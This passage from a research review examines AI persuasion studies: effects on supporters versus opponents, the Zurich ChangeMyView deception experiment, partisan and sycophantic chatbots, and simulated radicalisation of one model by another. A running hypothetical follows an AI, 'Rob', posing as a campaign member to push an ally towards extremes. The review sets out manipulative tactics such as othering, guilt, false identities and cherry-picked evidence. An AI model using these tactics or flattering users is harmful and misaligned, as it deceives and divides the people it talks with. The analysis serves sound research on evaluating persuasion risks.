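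These averages are small partly because at least half of each candidate's supporters had already said that they were 100% likely to vote, so their answers could not rise. Among Harris supporters who started below 100, those who talked with the pro-Harris model ended up 5.2 points more likely to vote than those who talked with the pro-Trump model. The matching gap for Trump supporters was 4.0 points. Among people who started at 100, both gaps were under 1 point.

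The evidence for this effect is weaker in the other elections. In Canada, Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in likelihood of voting between supporters who talked with a model advocating for their own candidate and supporters who talked with one advocating for the rival. In Poland, they found a significant difference among supporters of Rafał Trzaskowski but not among supporters of Karol Nawrocki.

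The Canadian data also show how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Among Mark Carney's supporters who talked with the pro-Carney model, ratings rose by 5.4 points for those who started below 100 and fell by 1.2 for those who started at 100. Ordinary drift between two answers could produce this pattern even if the model did not energise hesitant supporters, and the comparison between the two models showed no clear effect.

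Supporters sometimes moved away from their own side. When researchers had the pro-Nawrocki model argue without facts, his supporters shifted 3.3 points towards his opponent. Ratings near the end of a scale tend to drift back from it, which could explain some of this shift, but a poor argument from an ally may also make people doubt their position. Mackie and colleagues likewise found that weak arguments from a student's own group could be less persuasive than strong ones.

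Hackenburg and colleagues report an average effect of 9.4 points for everyone and 15.2 points for participants who initially disagreed. Their main text gives no matching figure for people who initially agreed, but the two averages limit what it could be. If half the participants had disagreed at the start, the rest must have moved by

(9.4 − 0.5 × 15.2) / 0.5 = 3.6 points

on average. If only 40% had disagreed, the figure would be about 5.5 points. The rest includes undecided people, who have more room to move than committed supporters, so the effect on someone like Nadia could have been smaller still. It would be surprising if it were zero, because these models persuaded mainly by supplying information, and supporters can learn new arguments for their own side too.

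Chen and colleagues' main measure can't show people becoming more committed to a view they already hold. They asked for agreement on a five-point scale and then reduced the answers to support or no support, so someone who went from agreeing to strongly agreeing counted as a supporter both times. Their appendix analyses the full scale, but in the second experiment every participant heard the case against their own view, so no model argued for a view the participant already held. They name polarization as a risk that researchers still need to benchmark.

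### Feelings, actions and manipulative moves

Lin and colleagues also used feeling thermometers to check whether the conversations changed how people felt about each side. In the American experiment, whether the model argued for Harris or Trump made no detectable difference to people's warmth towards Democrats or Republicans. The pattern was the same for people who had begun with warmer feelings towards a party. This is modest evidence that an openly artificial advocate doesn't provoke hostility merely by taking a side.

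In Canada and Poland, participants' feelings towards each side did depend on which model they had talked with. Canadians who had talked with the pro-Carney model felt 2.2 points warmer towards his party, the Liberals, than those who had talked with the model for his Conservative rival, Pierre Poilievre. Those who had talked with the pro-Poilievre model felt 3.9 points warmer towards the Conservatives than the other group did. In Poland, participants felt about 5 points warmer towards the voters of whichever candidate the model had supported. These differences could arise because a model increased warmth towards its own candidate's side or because the rival's model reduced it. The thermometers measured warmth towards whole parties or electorates, not factions within them.

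Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether people would act. Participants in the policy studies could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a non-profit that the researchers had invented. Talking with the manipulative model raised the odds of signing a petition in line with the model's goal by 34%, and talking with the other version raised them by 25%. The effect on donations was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These results combine people who changed their minds with people who already agreed. A study of same-side influence would need to separate the two groups, because persuading a supporter to sign something is much closer to what Rob does.

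The model's replies are a second kind of evidence. Another language model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal. The most common cues were fear, guilt and "othering and maligning", which means dividing people into an in-group and an out-group and attributing bad qualities to the out-group.

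Conversations that contained othering or made people doubt those around them were more likely to end in changed beliefs, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. These are correlations, so the model may have used different tactics on people who were already wavering. The automated reader was about 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human readers only 57% of the time on a set chosen to be hard.

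Still, counting cues could reveal a manipulative attempt such as Rob's attack on the "sell-outs", whether or not it worked. A reader would have to recognise that the out-group here is a faction of her own group. The definition's examples of scapegoating and blame allow for this but don't mention it.

Chen and colleagues rated 4,790 conversations for ten strategies and found that calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant contact a representative, were associated with the largest shifts towards the model's position. Challenging and rebutting the participant were associated with smaller shifts. All of these participants initially disagreed with the model's position, so it isn't clear that the same strategies would work on people who already agree. A model would also have little to rebut in a conversation with someone it agrees with.

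Akbulut and colleagues set two limits on their work that apply to Rob's case. They studied conversations between one person and one model, so their work only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. They also treated the model itself as the manipulator and didn't assess the risk of someone using it as a tool in an influence campaign.

### Tests built on ChangeMyView

Another group of tests uses r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster whose view changes, even slightly, awards a "delta" to the commenter who changed it. The forum provides thousands of real arguments and a record of which ones worked.

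The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024) describes an offline test that used this material. OpenAI's models wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters scored these replies and the original human ones for persuasiveness without knowing which were which. OpenAI placed its models at the time in roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of the human replies. The test did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. A rater who already disagreed with a post might rate a reply to it highly, and the person who wrote the post did not take part. The test is now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of formally tracked risks in 2025.

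Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran the test on the live forum, posting more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. One version of the system wrote generic replies. A second personalised its replies to the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, as guessed from their past posts. A third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would write like a successful member of the community.

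According to the researchers' unpublished draft, the personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the community-styled ones 9%, compared with 3% for human users. The human users chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, so the gap between 3% and 18% doesn't isolate the AI's advantage. The one-point gap between personalised and generic comments fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that personalisation adds less than a point on their scale.

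All three versions of the comments posed as ordinary users, so every comment had the benefit of apparent membership. The low score for community-styled comments therefore doesn't show that fitting in is no help. The experiment compared writing styles, and it can't show how the same comments would have done if they had been labeled as coming from an AI.

Some of the accounts claimed more specific identities, including a male survivor of rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The last claim could signal to some readers that the account was on their side, and could sway others because it was surprising, much as Cohen's students were more swayed when a party acted out of character. But the model produced these identities where they suited an argument, and the researchers didn't assign them at random, so nobody can separate the effect of the claimed identity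 from that of the argument or the topic.

The forum's rules limit what either test can detect. A direct reply to a post must challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question. If Nadia wrote that the council should keep the pool open, a commenter couldn't just agree and urge her on. A reply arguing that she should demand more might count as a challenge and earn a delta, but few exchanges take that form. Posters have also said they are willing to reconsider, which makes them unlike most members of a campaign.

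The people in the Zurich experiment never consented to take part. The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated comments, and its moderators learned of the study only after the researchers had finished collecting data. The moderators told users in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. Many users were angry that the researchers had experimented on them and had tried to persuade them with AI-generated comments containing made-up experiences of sexual violence and racism.

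The researchers replied that they couldn't have run a realistic test if people had known about it, that the question was important for society, and that they had checked every comment by hand before posting it. The university's ethics committee had warned them that the project was exceptionally challenging and advised them to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, but initially argued that the risks were small and the findings important enough to publish. After Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

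Munger's Twitter experiment also deceived people without their consent, but his accounts only sent harassers one fixed message asking them to stop. The Zurich accounts held persuasive exchanges with people who had come to a forum for honest disagreement, and used personal information those people hadn't offered for that purpose. The need for realism explains why the researchers wanted to hide the study, but not why they invented trauma for the accounts, especially since they didn't design the experiment to measure what the identities contributed.

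The dispute has made it harder to ask a platform or an ethics board to permit a false identity, which research on same-side persuaders needs to test. Laboratory studies can handle this problem better because volunteers can agree to some deception in advance and learn the truth at the end, as they did in the DeepMind studies.

### The case for testing on opponents

Researchers have good reasons to concentrate on opponents. Opponents have counterarguments ready and a motive to use them, so a model that persuades them has passed a demanding test. It seems reasonable to expect that the same model could also encourage people who agree with it. In an election, persuading a supporter of one candidate to vote for the other also changes the margin by two votes, whereas the margin stays the same if someone already certain to vote for a candidate becomes more enthusiastic.

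An ordinary opinion scale also works poorly for supporters. In the reviews of the election paper, a referee worried about a ceiling effect among people with strong opinions and doubted that a move from 100 to 98 meant much. The referee suggested looking more closely at people who had crossed the midpoint. Hackenburg and colleagues chose the issues for their first set of conversations partly because public support for them was moderate, so opinions could move in either direction. There is also an ethical reason for caution. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment isn't defensible, and making people more hostile to their neighbours could easily count as real harm.

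These arguments justify testing opponents, but they don't show that the results carry over to supporters. Opponents move more points because they start further from the persuader's position. Participants who disagreed with the stance shifted by 15.2 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The two groups can also respond differently. In the American election experiment, the models changed opponents' preferences and supporters' voting intentions, so a test of preferences alone would have missed most of the effect on supporters.

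The ceiling depends on the question asked. Nadia's support for the pool can't rise much, but her view on whether to compromise could still change a lot. Lin and colleagues found a ceiling effect when they asked committed supporters whether they would vote, and larger effects among those who weren't yet certain. Researchers studying supporters need to ask about something those supporters haven't already decided.

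Existing data may supply some of the missing evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded each person's view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and they have published their replication materials. Anyone could use these to estimate how far the models moved people who started above the midpoint, and whether the models that were best at moving opponents were also best at moving supporters. If the models ranked similarly on both, the defence of current tests would be much stronger, at least for openly artificial chatbots and policy questions.

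## Experiments in which the AI takes the participant's side

In the large persuasion studies, the chatbot had no political identity. Other researchers have given a chatbot a party, told people that it leaned towards their opponents, or had it agree with whatever they already thought. Each of these experiments tests part of what Rob does. A party label alone didn't make people's positions more extreme. Agreeing with people did make their positions more extreme in some political conversations, but across a wider range of decisions, talking with an agreeable chatbot brought people's views closer together. In none of these experiments did the chatbot both claim to be on the participant's side and push them towards a more extreme position.

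### A chatbot that speaks for a party

Kim and colleagues ran their experiment in September 2025 with Democrats and Republicans. Each participant picked the political issue that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. GPT-4.1 condensed these into one sentence, which the participant could correct. Participants then rated their agreement with the sentence from 0 to 100 and guessed how Democrats and Republicans would rate it.

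The chatbot, which also ran on GPT-4.1, first stated which party's viewpoint it was speaking from and whether it agreed with the participant. The conversation lasted at most four exchanges. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again and rated how warmly they felt towards each party.

Before the conversation, affective polarization averaged 47.5 points. The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, which spoke for the participant's own party and agreed:

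| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Satisfaction (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | −2.28 | +0.86 | −0.80 |
| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | −1.03 | +4.27 | −0.28 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | −0.74 | +2.28 | −0.71 |

The other-party chatbot that agreed with participants lowered affective polarization mostly by making them warmer towards the other party. The drop in affective polarization from the other-party chatbot that disagreed is less certain, because it shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out everyone who had misread their chatbot's stance. The researchers suspect that this drop came partly from their instruction to keep the conversation civil.

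The averages also combine different results for the two parties. Disagreement from their own side lowered affective polarization by about 5 points among Democrats but only 1 point among Republicans, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. A test of same-side influence on one party's supporters might therefore be a poor guide to its effect on the other's.

The best test of what Rob's party membership adds is to compare the two chatbots that agreed with participants, since they differed only in party. People who heard agreement from their own party did not become more extreme than people who heard it from the other party. In an analysis that left out 97 pilot participants, the other-party group moved 1.3 points further towards the extremes than the own-party group (95% confidence interval about −0.3 to 3.0). Among people who had correctly understood the chatbot's stance, the difference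 was 0.7 points (about −0.9 to 2.3). So the own-party label probably added no more than a point to extremity in this setting.

The setting made such an effect hard to find, though. Participants were rating a summary of what they had just written, so most of them presumably started close to 100 and had little room to go higher.

Among the 799 people who chose to discuss the economy, agreement from the other party led to positions 3.6 points more extreme than agreement from their own party did. This result is exploratory and could be due to chance, but it resembles Cohen's finding that a party was more persuasive when it acted out of character. An evaluation that tested only in-group speakers could miss the influence of a supposed opponent who agrees with the target.

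People were most satisfied with the own-party chatbot that agreed with them, and most willing to have a similar conversation again. This could matter more outside the laboratory, where people choose whom to talk to and a persuader they enjoy talking to gets many more chances to influence them. An experiment that assigns everyone the same four-exchange conversation doesn't measure this advantage.

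### What was left after a month

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey that Kim and colleagues presented as an unrelated study. Most differences between the groups had disappeared. The exception was that people who had talked with the disagreeing own-party chatbot still saw their party's position as further from their own. Their perceived gap was 3.9 points wider than that of people whose own-party chatbot had agreed, down from 5.4 points just after the conversation. Before the experiment, participants had perceived an average gap of 13 points. The supplementary material also describes lasting effects of agreement from the other party's chatbot, but these were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

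The one lasting effect was on how people saw their own side, which is also what Rob's operator most wants to change. Nadia could keep all her opinions about the pool and still come to feel that the rest of the group doesn't share them. But learning that others on your side disagree with you can also be harmless or even useful, since parties do contain a range of views and people often overestimate how much their own side agrees.

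It isn't clear that disagreement caused the effect. The researchers had also told the disagreeing chatbots, but not the agreeing ones, to correct people's misconceptions about how uniform the parties are. Only 269 of the 502 people assigned to the disagreeing own-party chatbot said afterwards that it had mostly disagreed with them. The researchers also asked about the party as a whole, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had turned against a particular wing of it.

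None of the chatbots changed people's support for more drastic acts, such as partisan violence or undemocratic practices that would help their party. Most answers were already below 20 out of 100, so a chatbot had little room to reduce this support but plenty of room to increase it. Questions like these would therefore suit a test of a persuader who pushes people towards the extreme.

### How far this is from Rob

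Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to an AI. It presented the viewpoint of many Democrats or Republicans, which made it more like a spokesperson than a member of the party.

The researchers told the agreeing chatbot to affirm the participant's view and add a point of view of its own. They didn't tell it to push the participant further, for example by saying that the participant should demand more or that party members who wanted less were traitors. The experiment therefore shows what happens when an apparent ally agrees, which is only the first half of Rob's message.

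Finally, the difference between the two own-party chatbots is hard to interpret because no group skipped the political conversation. A 3.1-point difference in affective polarization, for example, could arise because the agreeing chatbot raised it by 2 points and the disagreeing one lowered it by 1.1, or because the agreeing chatbot had no effect and the disagreeing one lowered it by 3.1. Agreement from one's own side is polarizing only in the first case.

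### When people think the chatbot favours their opponents

A persuader who poses as a member of the target's side might gain influence simply by avoiding the suspicion that an opponent attracts. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, measured how much that suspicion reduces persuasion. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view in a three-round conversation.

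One group saw a blank screen before the conversation. A second read that AI systems can have biases, which their developers try to correct, but was not told which way the biases lean. Two more groups read either a weaker or a stronger warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other party's side. The stronger version included a photograph of Sam Altman, a founder of the company behind ChatGPT, with a politician from that party.

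Without a warning, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion (confidence interval 16% to 40%). The milder warning reduced persuasion by 23%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than the neutral one did, so people were reacting to the direction of the bias and not just to the idea that the chatbot might be biased.

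In the transcripts, people who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but they weren't noticeably more dismissive. Mackie and colleagues, by contrast, found that students mostly ignored an outsider's arguments, whatever their quality. Here, a persuader with a reputation for favouring the other side still kept almost three-quarters of its effect.

In the experiment by Tappin and colleagues, a party leader's disagreement didn't weaken arguments from other sources. When DiGiuseppe and Robison cast doubt on the source of the arguments, the arguments became somewhat less persuasive. This suggests that a lab has to test a model's arguments and its apparent identity together.

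However, DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't tell any participants that ChatGPT favoured their own party. Their result therefore shows that people resist a persuader they associate with their opponents, but not that they give an ally more credit than a neutral source. If allies get no extra credit, Rob's false identity would help him mainly by hiding whom he works for. That could still be a large advantage in Nadia's group, where everyone would distrust a message from the council leader's office.

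*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, compared arguments based on each side's views. The 867 American participants talked with a chatbot about legalising the sale of kidneys or about free trade. One version explained why people in the participant's own party supported the policy, and another explained why people in the rival party opposed it. A control group wrote a paragraph about their own view.

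The own-party chatbot increased support for the policy by 0.33 standard deviations, and the rival-party chatbot increased it by 0.21. Sheen calls the two equivalent because the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. But with fewer than 300 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from no difference to an own-party advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is almost as large as the own-party chatbot's whole effect. A week later, the people who had talked with a chatbot no longer differed significantly from the control group.

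Both chatbots described a party's views from the outside, and their reasons differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of who is speaking. It does suggest that a persuader can move people by telling them what their opponents want. Even if Rob weren't a member, he might strengthen Nadia's opposition to shorter winter hours just by mentioning that the council leader likes the idea.

### Chatbots that agree with everyone

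Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users. Researchers study it mainly because ordinary chatbots do it without being asked. Sycophantic chatbots don't claim to belong to any group, so experiments with them provide evidence about the effect of agreement without claimed group membership.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o, according to Hedrih's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (2026). Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, some with one that questioned it, and some with one that had no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration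 and universal healthcare, and the third added models from other companies.

Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and more certain of them. In the third experiment, the researchers separated the facts a chatbot offered from its praise. One-sided facts caused most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Rob offers Nadia both, and this result suggests that his accurate but selective budget figures would change her position more than his thanks for her leafleting.

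Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting the stock market and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without help, talked with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one that the researchers had made more sycophantic.

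They measure polarization as the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. Suppose people who lean towards generosity would give a stranger $6 on average, and the others $2. If the two groups gave $5.50 and $2.50 after talking with a chatbot, the gap would have shrunk from $4 to $3, and the chatbot would have depolarized their choices.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Averaged over the tasks, it gave 63% more arguments for the participant's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking with it narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations compared with deciding alone. The narrowing was statistically significant in 10 of the 30 tasks, and the gap widened significantly in only one. By contrast, 82% of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected the chatbot to polarize people's choices.

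The gap probably narrowed because the chatbot also brought up things people hadn't considered. On tasks with a correct answer, it made people more accurate. The more sycophantic version mentioned fewer considerations against the user's leaning, and most of the narrowing disappeared. But even this version didn't significantly widen the gap compared with no conversation.

In both sets of experiments, a more sycophantic chatbot left people further apart or more extreme than a less sycophantic one. The results differ on whether agreement makes people more extreme than they would have been without the conversation. Rathje and colleagues found that it did on divisive political issues when they told a chatbot to validate people, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that it didn't across a broad set of mostly non-political decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann also note that in the earlier experiments,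 ordinary chatbots had no effect on political attitudes and specially instructed ones shifted them only sometimes.

The political results are more relevant to Nadia, because she is part of a campaign and Rob is trying to influence her. Rob also has no reason to mention the other side's best points, and mentioning them seems to be what made the ordinary chatbot harmless. However, agreeable AI did not polarize its users in most of the tasks in the larger range, so a lab can't assume that it always will. The gap measure can also miss one side becoming more extreme. If generous people became a little more generous and stingy people became much less stingy, the gap would shrink.

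The experiments also seem to conflict on whether people like a chatbot that agrees with them. In the first set, participants preferred agreeing chatbots to disagreeing ones, but in the second, extra sycophancy made a chatbot less enjoyable and less useful. Both results can be true if people like agreement only up to a point, in which case a persuader who only flattered Nadia might start to annoy her.

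### How true facts can mislead

A one-sided selection of facts can make even a careful thinker too confident. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with a model of someone who updates their beliefs correctly after each new piece of evidence. This person gets closer to the truth if the evidence is a fair sample. But if a chatbot picks examples that fit what they already believe, and they mistake these for a fair sample, they become more and more certain without learning anything about whether they are right.

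Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 60% chance that the council is negotiating in bad faith, or odds of 1.5 to 1. She believes that 80% of the council's letters would be evasive if it were acting in bad faith, and 40% if it weren't. Each evasive letter should then double the odds, because 80% is twice 40%. If Rob shows her three evasive letters, the odds rise to 3, then 6, then 12 to 1, or 92%. All three letters are real, but Rob searched the files for evasive ones, and he could have found three whether or not the council was acting in good faith.

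The letters would barely change Nadia's mind if she knew how he had chosen them, but she assumes that a fellow member is passing on what he happened to come across. This is one way a false identity could make honest evidence more persuasive, although none of these experiments tested it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the model with a number puzzle. They showed 557 people the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to work out the underlying rule, which was that all three numbers had to be even. A chatbot then provided more sequences. Among people who saw random sequences that followed the rule, 29.5% discovered it. When an ordinary chatbot chose the sequences, 5.9% did. People in that group became about as overconfident as those whose chatbot was deliberately agreeable. The puzzle involved no opposing sides or resentment, so the result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would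 be in politics.

### Agreement in a quarrel

The sycophancy experiments closest to within-group division weren't about politics either, but about personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the users described deceiving or harming someone. In their experiments with 2,405 people, a conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

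Nadia's dispute with the members who want shorter winter hours is partly a conflict of this kind. If Rob tells her she has every right to be angry, she might become less willing to make peace with them, whether or not her opinion about the pool changes. Asking whether people would apologise to someone on their own side, or work with that person again, may therefore be a better test of Rob's effect than another question about policy. These experiments compared the sycophantic AI with one that challenged the user, so it's hard to say how much of the difference came from the sycophantic AI making things worse.

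### Why agreeing isn't the same as belonging

A sycophantic chatbot follows its user's views. If the user came to favour a compromise, the chatbot would call it sensible. A persuader posing as the user's ally agrees only as far as this helps it move the user towards a goal that someone else chose, and it would call the user a sell-out if the compromise got in the way of that goal. Experiments on sycophancy let each participant set the direction, so they can't measure how well a model steers people towards its operator's goal.

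If a member of Nadia's group tells her that the council leader should resign, she also learns something about what people in her group think. She wouldn't learn that from an outsider who agreed with her.

An AI that agrees with people can easily seem to belong to their group. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment thought a chatbot represented their own party more accurately when it agreed with them. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. An account that always backed the campaign could therefore come across as a fair-minded member without claiming to be one, and it might also avoid the 28% penalty that DiGiuseppe and Robison measured. Researchers who want to separate agreement from group membership need to ask participants who they think is speaking, because participants may assume a membership that the experiment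 didn't state.

### Early attempts to make models write as partisans

Before chatbots could easily hold persuasive conversations, researchers tested whether a model could write a convincing message in a party's voice. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to write as a Democrat or a Republican. The messages used the party's language and beliefs but never named the party. The 4,955 American participants read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged.

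Messages in the voice of the reader's own party weren't significantly more persuasive than messages in the other party's voice or no party's voice. There were two exceptions. Messages claiming that elections are rigged moved readers 4.3 points more when the voice matched their party than when it didn't, and messages against vaccine mandates moved them 3.7 points more. Both differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing several issues. However, a matching voice had no clear advantage over an ordinary GPT-4 message in either case, so the differences may have arisen because the mismatched voice put readers off.

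The overall result is only weak evidence that a partisan voice doesn't help. Readers correctly identified the model's party just 46% of the time, so most of them can't have been reacting to someone they recognised as a fellow partisan. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 either misunderstood what each party's supporters believed or reduced them to a stereotype. Current models may be much better at this, and people like Rob's operator can now have a model copy one real person's writing, as the Iranian case showed. A new version of the experiment would be informative only if readers recognised the model's party.

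### Whether an AI label weakens the message

If people are less persuaded by text they know an AI wrote, experiments with openly AI chatbots underestimate how persuasive the same model could be when posing as a person. An experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025) suggests that this effect may be small. According to the paper's title, dialogues with language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when people perceive the AI as human. Kim and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that conversations with an AI can be about as effective as conversations between people.

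This result suggests that researchers may be able to measure the strength of a model's arguments without deceiving anyone. It also suggests that warning readers that an AI wrote a message may do little to protect them, which is a problem for policies that rely on labels. But talking someone out of a conspiracy theory means arguing against their beliefs, and an unknown human is still a stranger to them. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a label would affect a persuader who relies on being seen as one of the group.

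There is some reason to expect a label to have a bigger effect in Rob's case. In the experiments on conformity, people went along with humans more than with robots. Good arguments may still persuade people who learn that a machine wrote them, but the wish to fit in probably won't. A label on Rob's messages would also reveal that he had lied about who he was.

That depends on how Nadia interprets the label. Many people use AI to tidy up their writing, and she might assume Rob is a neighbour who does the same, in which case she would still think he was on her side. Telling her who was running the account could make more difference, because the warnings about ChatGPT's political leanings worked by changing whose side people thought it was on.

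## Tests on simulated targets and simulated platforms

When language models play the targets, researchers can tell a persuader to make a target's existing beliefs more extreme, which none of the experiments on people did. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* that one model could do this to another on all six of their measures. Anthropic has built simulated social media platforms on which its models run entire influence campaigns, and a version of one recent model came close to the maximum score. Tests like these can help compare models, but they can't show how much harm a model would do to people.

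### Why evaluators use simulated people

Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) note in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* that researchers can use simulated people to study social behaviour at a fraction of the cost of surveys or experiments. Simulation also saves time. Anthropic now tests a model in 48 simulated campaigns, each representing several weeks of activity. With volunteers, each campaign would need its own platform and enough people to fill it.

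The ethical reason is more important. An experiment could estrange a real Nadia from half her committee, and explaining the deception afterwards might not repair those friendships.

Simulation also makes some measurements easier. Researchers can put the same simulated Nadia through two conversations from an identical starting point, one with Rob and one without. They can also question her partway through and then delete the questions from her record of the conversation. Asking the real Nadia every few minutes whether she would join a violent protest would probably change the rest of the conversation.

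### One model radicalising another

Seckin and colleagues simulated 3,309 people. Each had the age, religion, job, political leaning and other traits of a single respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, so the traits came in realistic combinations. One copy of a language model played the person, and another played an influencer.

The influencer first chatted with the target to find a belief that mattered to the target. The target then chose the belief it cared about least from a list of ten trivial ones, such as that violets are more appealing than roses. In the resonance condition, the influencer tried over a 30-turn conversation to make the target more extreme about the important belief. In the persuasion condition, it did the same for the trivial belief. Each condition had its own control, in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally.

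Every five turns, the researchers asked how important the belief was to the target and how warmly it felt towards the belief's supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war for the belief.

The influencer made targets more extreme than the controls on every measure, even when the belief was trivial. For trivial beliefs, the effect on violent protest was small and took about ten turns to appear.

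To compare the two conditions, Seckin and colleagues used a difference in differences. They calculated how much the influencer added to the control result for the important belief, and subtracted how much it added for the trivial one:

Δ = (R_U − R_C) − (P_U − P_C)

R is the average answer in the resonance condition, and P is the average answer in the persuasion condition. U marks conversations where the influencer could use any tactic, and C marks the controls.

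Suppose that after talking with the influencer, targets feel 70 points warmer towards supporters of the important belief than towards its opponents. If that gap is 40 points after the control conversation, the influencer has added 30 points. If the gaps for the trivial belief are 35 and 20 points, the influencer has added 15 there, and Δ is 30 − 15 = 15. Subtracting the controls is necessary because targets already care more about the important belief.

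Δ was positive on all six measures and grew over the conversation, so amplifying a belief the target already held worked better than promoting one it considered unimportant. Δ was also positive from the start, which Seckin and colleagues attribute to the target's stronger initial attachment to the important belief. That explanation doesn't quite work, because the control targets had the same attachment, so the formula should cancel it out. An effect within the first few turns could explain the early gap.

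The researchers also checked whether the target's answers were just drifting upwards. They asked about a second belief related to the important one, and it became more extreme too, while the trivial belief changed much less. This is some evidence that the target was responding to the content of the conversation. But some of the related beliefs were almost paraphrases of the important ones, so it would have been odd for only one to change. For example, one target believed that satisfying jobs improve well-being, and its related belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health.

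Seckin and colleagues then compared seven tactics for amplifying the important belief, including flattery, emotional support and criticism of the belief's opponents. All of them worked better than the control, and none was best on every measure. Most of the increase came early in the conversation, and the answers then levelled off or fell slightly.

Criticising opponents is the tactic closest to Rob's, although he attacks members of his own group. It produced the strongest commitments to time and violence, but judging by average scores, it seemed to produce less affective polarization than the other tactics. This was mostly because some influencers had criticised the belief itself and some targets had mixed up its supporters and opponents. In 4.3% of the conversations using this tactic, the target ended up colder towards the belief's supporters than towards its opponents. When the researchers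 removed such cases, the tactic polarized targets about as much as the others did.

### What the resonance result leaves open

The influencer never presented itself as a member of the target's group. Its closest tactic was sharing the target's opinion, which an outsider can also do. The experiment therefore tests the direction in which Rob pushes, but not his false identity.

Many of the targets' beliefs weren't political. They concerned retirement, time outdoors or how people present themselves online. People who value time outdoors, for example, don't usually belong to an organisation that could expel its moderates, and it is hard to interpret a model's agreement to go to war for such a belief. The questions about warmth covered supporters and opponents, so the answers couldn't show division among the supporters.

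The comparison between resonance and persuasion also varies both how much targets already cared about a belief and what the belief was about. The important beliefs were about subjects such as work and money troubles, while the trivial ones were about flowers and the best time to shower. A person might be easier to stir up about work than about flowers, whatever they believed beforehand. A cleaner test would use one belief and compare targets who already cared about it with targets who didn't. Neither condition tried to change the mind of someone who disagreed, so the result doesn't show whether supporters are easier to influence than opponents, the focus of most persuasion studies.

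The control influencer stayed neutral, so the measured effect combines agreeing with the target and pushing the target further. The experiments on sycophancy found that agreement alone can affect people, so a test of Rob's influence would also need a speaker who agrees with the target without pushing further.

The questionnaire has a further problem. The researchers told the influencer what its own feelings and commitments were, using some of the same scales on which the target would later answer. These values were extreme in the main conditions and neutral in the controls. If the influencer mentioned them, the target could have scored as more extreme just by repeating numbers from the conversation. People also repeat numbers they have heard, but we can't assume that they do it to the same degree.

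Seckin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, as both the influencer and the target. They got similar results with Qwen3-8B, another small model. A more capable model might be more persuasive as the influencer but also harder to persuade as the target.

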